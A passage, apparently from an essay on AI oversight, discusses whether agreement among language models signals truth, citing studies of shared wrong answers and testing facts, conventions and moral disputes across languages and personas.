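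Models from different companies also agreed on wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15, about twice as often as their separate answer patterns would predict. The answer key may have been wrong for some of these questions.

Ding recommends using agreement to decide where to spend effort, not which answers to trust. A rule that stopped sampling once enough answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. Panels of AI judges partly motivated the study, but it tested models on answering questions, not on grading other people's work. On grading tasks with several defensible ratings, agreement could be a worse guide than these correlations suggest.

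In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the GPT-4.1 answers to find out why wrong answers agree. For each question, they used other runs to estimate which wrong answers the model tends to give, then simulated independent answers with the same tendencies. These simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong runs on the science questions, and 59% to 78% on the mathematics questions. For five newer open-weight models, they reproduced nearly all of it.

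Most of this agreement therefore arises in the same way as the agreement on "oak". Each answer is a separate draw from a model that is much more likely to give one option than any other. The analysis doesn't show why that option is so likely, so an overseer would still have to compare models trained on different text.

### Three questions

Models that have learned the boiling point of water at sea level should answer 100 °C however the overseer phrases the question, or 212 °F if asked for Fahrenheit. The number depends on a convention, and Anders Celsius's own scale originally put the boiling point at 0, but changing the scale doesn't change when water boils. The answer should also stay the same when the models respond in Hindi or play a Peruvian cook. If the overseer points out that water boils at about 88 °C in La Paz, the models should keep their answer and explain that air pressure is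 lower at that altitude. The table's column for known facts shows this pattern. Anyone near the sea with a good thermometer can check the answer.

The claim that "oak" is the best tree to name would pass some of the same tests. Oak dominated Parikh's census among both old and new models, with or without the one-word limit. An overseer who checked only later models and small changes of wording could mistake the claim for a fact.

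Other changes would probably break the agreement. A model speaking as a Canadian might name "maple", and one speaking as a Malagasy farmer might name "baobab". The evidence test is more decisive, because no discovery about trees could show that "oak" was the wrong tree to name. If the overseer says that "oak" is already taken, a model will name another tree, but its first answer wasn't a mistake.

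Tests on whether assisting a suicide is wrong would give mixed results. Information about how well palliative care relieves pain, or how often relatives pressure patients, could reasonably change a model's verdict. Part of the disagreement is therefore factual, and the overseer can test that part separately. Whether Swiss law permits assistance is also a factual question, and it does, provided the helper has no selfish motive.

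Suppose the models then accept all the same facts and still agree that it is wrong. If they changed their verdict when adopting the persona of a Swiss doctor, an expressivist might attribute the change to a difference in attitudes. A realist could reply that one of the personas is mistaken, like the believer in a flat Earth. Later models could reach a different verdict because of better reasoning, a change in public opinion or a new rule from the developer. The overseer can use the table to remove the factual disagreements, but not to classify the moral question that remains, and so should still record that question as disputed.

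### Cases that defeat the tests

Physicists say that electrons have a negative charge because Benjamin Franklin chose which kind of electricity to call positive. If he had chosen the opposite, physics would work equally well with positive electrons. But changing the language, persona or body of modern text would not lead a competent model to call electrons positive, and more capable models will give the same answer, so the sign of the electron's charge looks like a known fact in every row of the table.

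An overseer can discover the convention only by asking whether the opposite choice would have worked equally well. That is easy here because historians know about Franklin. It would be much harder in a case like Burge's isolated society, where nobody has imagined a different language, because models are unlikely to suggest an alternative that nobody has written about. A moral belief that every society held would pass the same tests, whether people had recognised a moral truth or had inherited the belief from their ancestors in the way Street describes.

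A fact recorded in only one language can fail the tests. Suppose that a fire in an Estonian village church is recorded only in a local Estonian-language chronicle, which dates it to 1743. Models answer "1743" in Estonian but guess various years in other languages, and models trained without Estonian text never give that date. The table would suggest a local custom, and a vote across languages could reject the correct answer.

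Here the overseer can translate the chronicle and show it to all the models. If they then answer "1743" in every language, they lacked only the information. But a translated description of a local custom would also make them agree about what the villagers do, so the overseer still has to ask whether another answer would have served the village as well. This question distinguishes a custom like the market day, which the villagers could have agreed to set differently, from a fact like the year of their fire.
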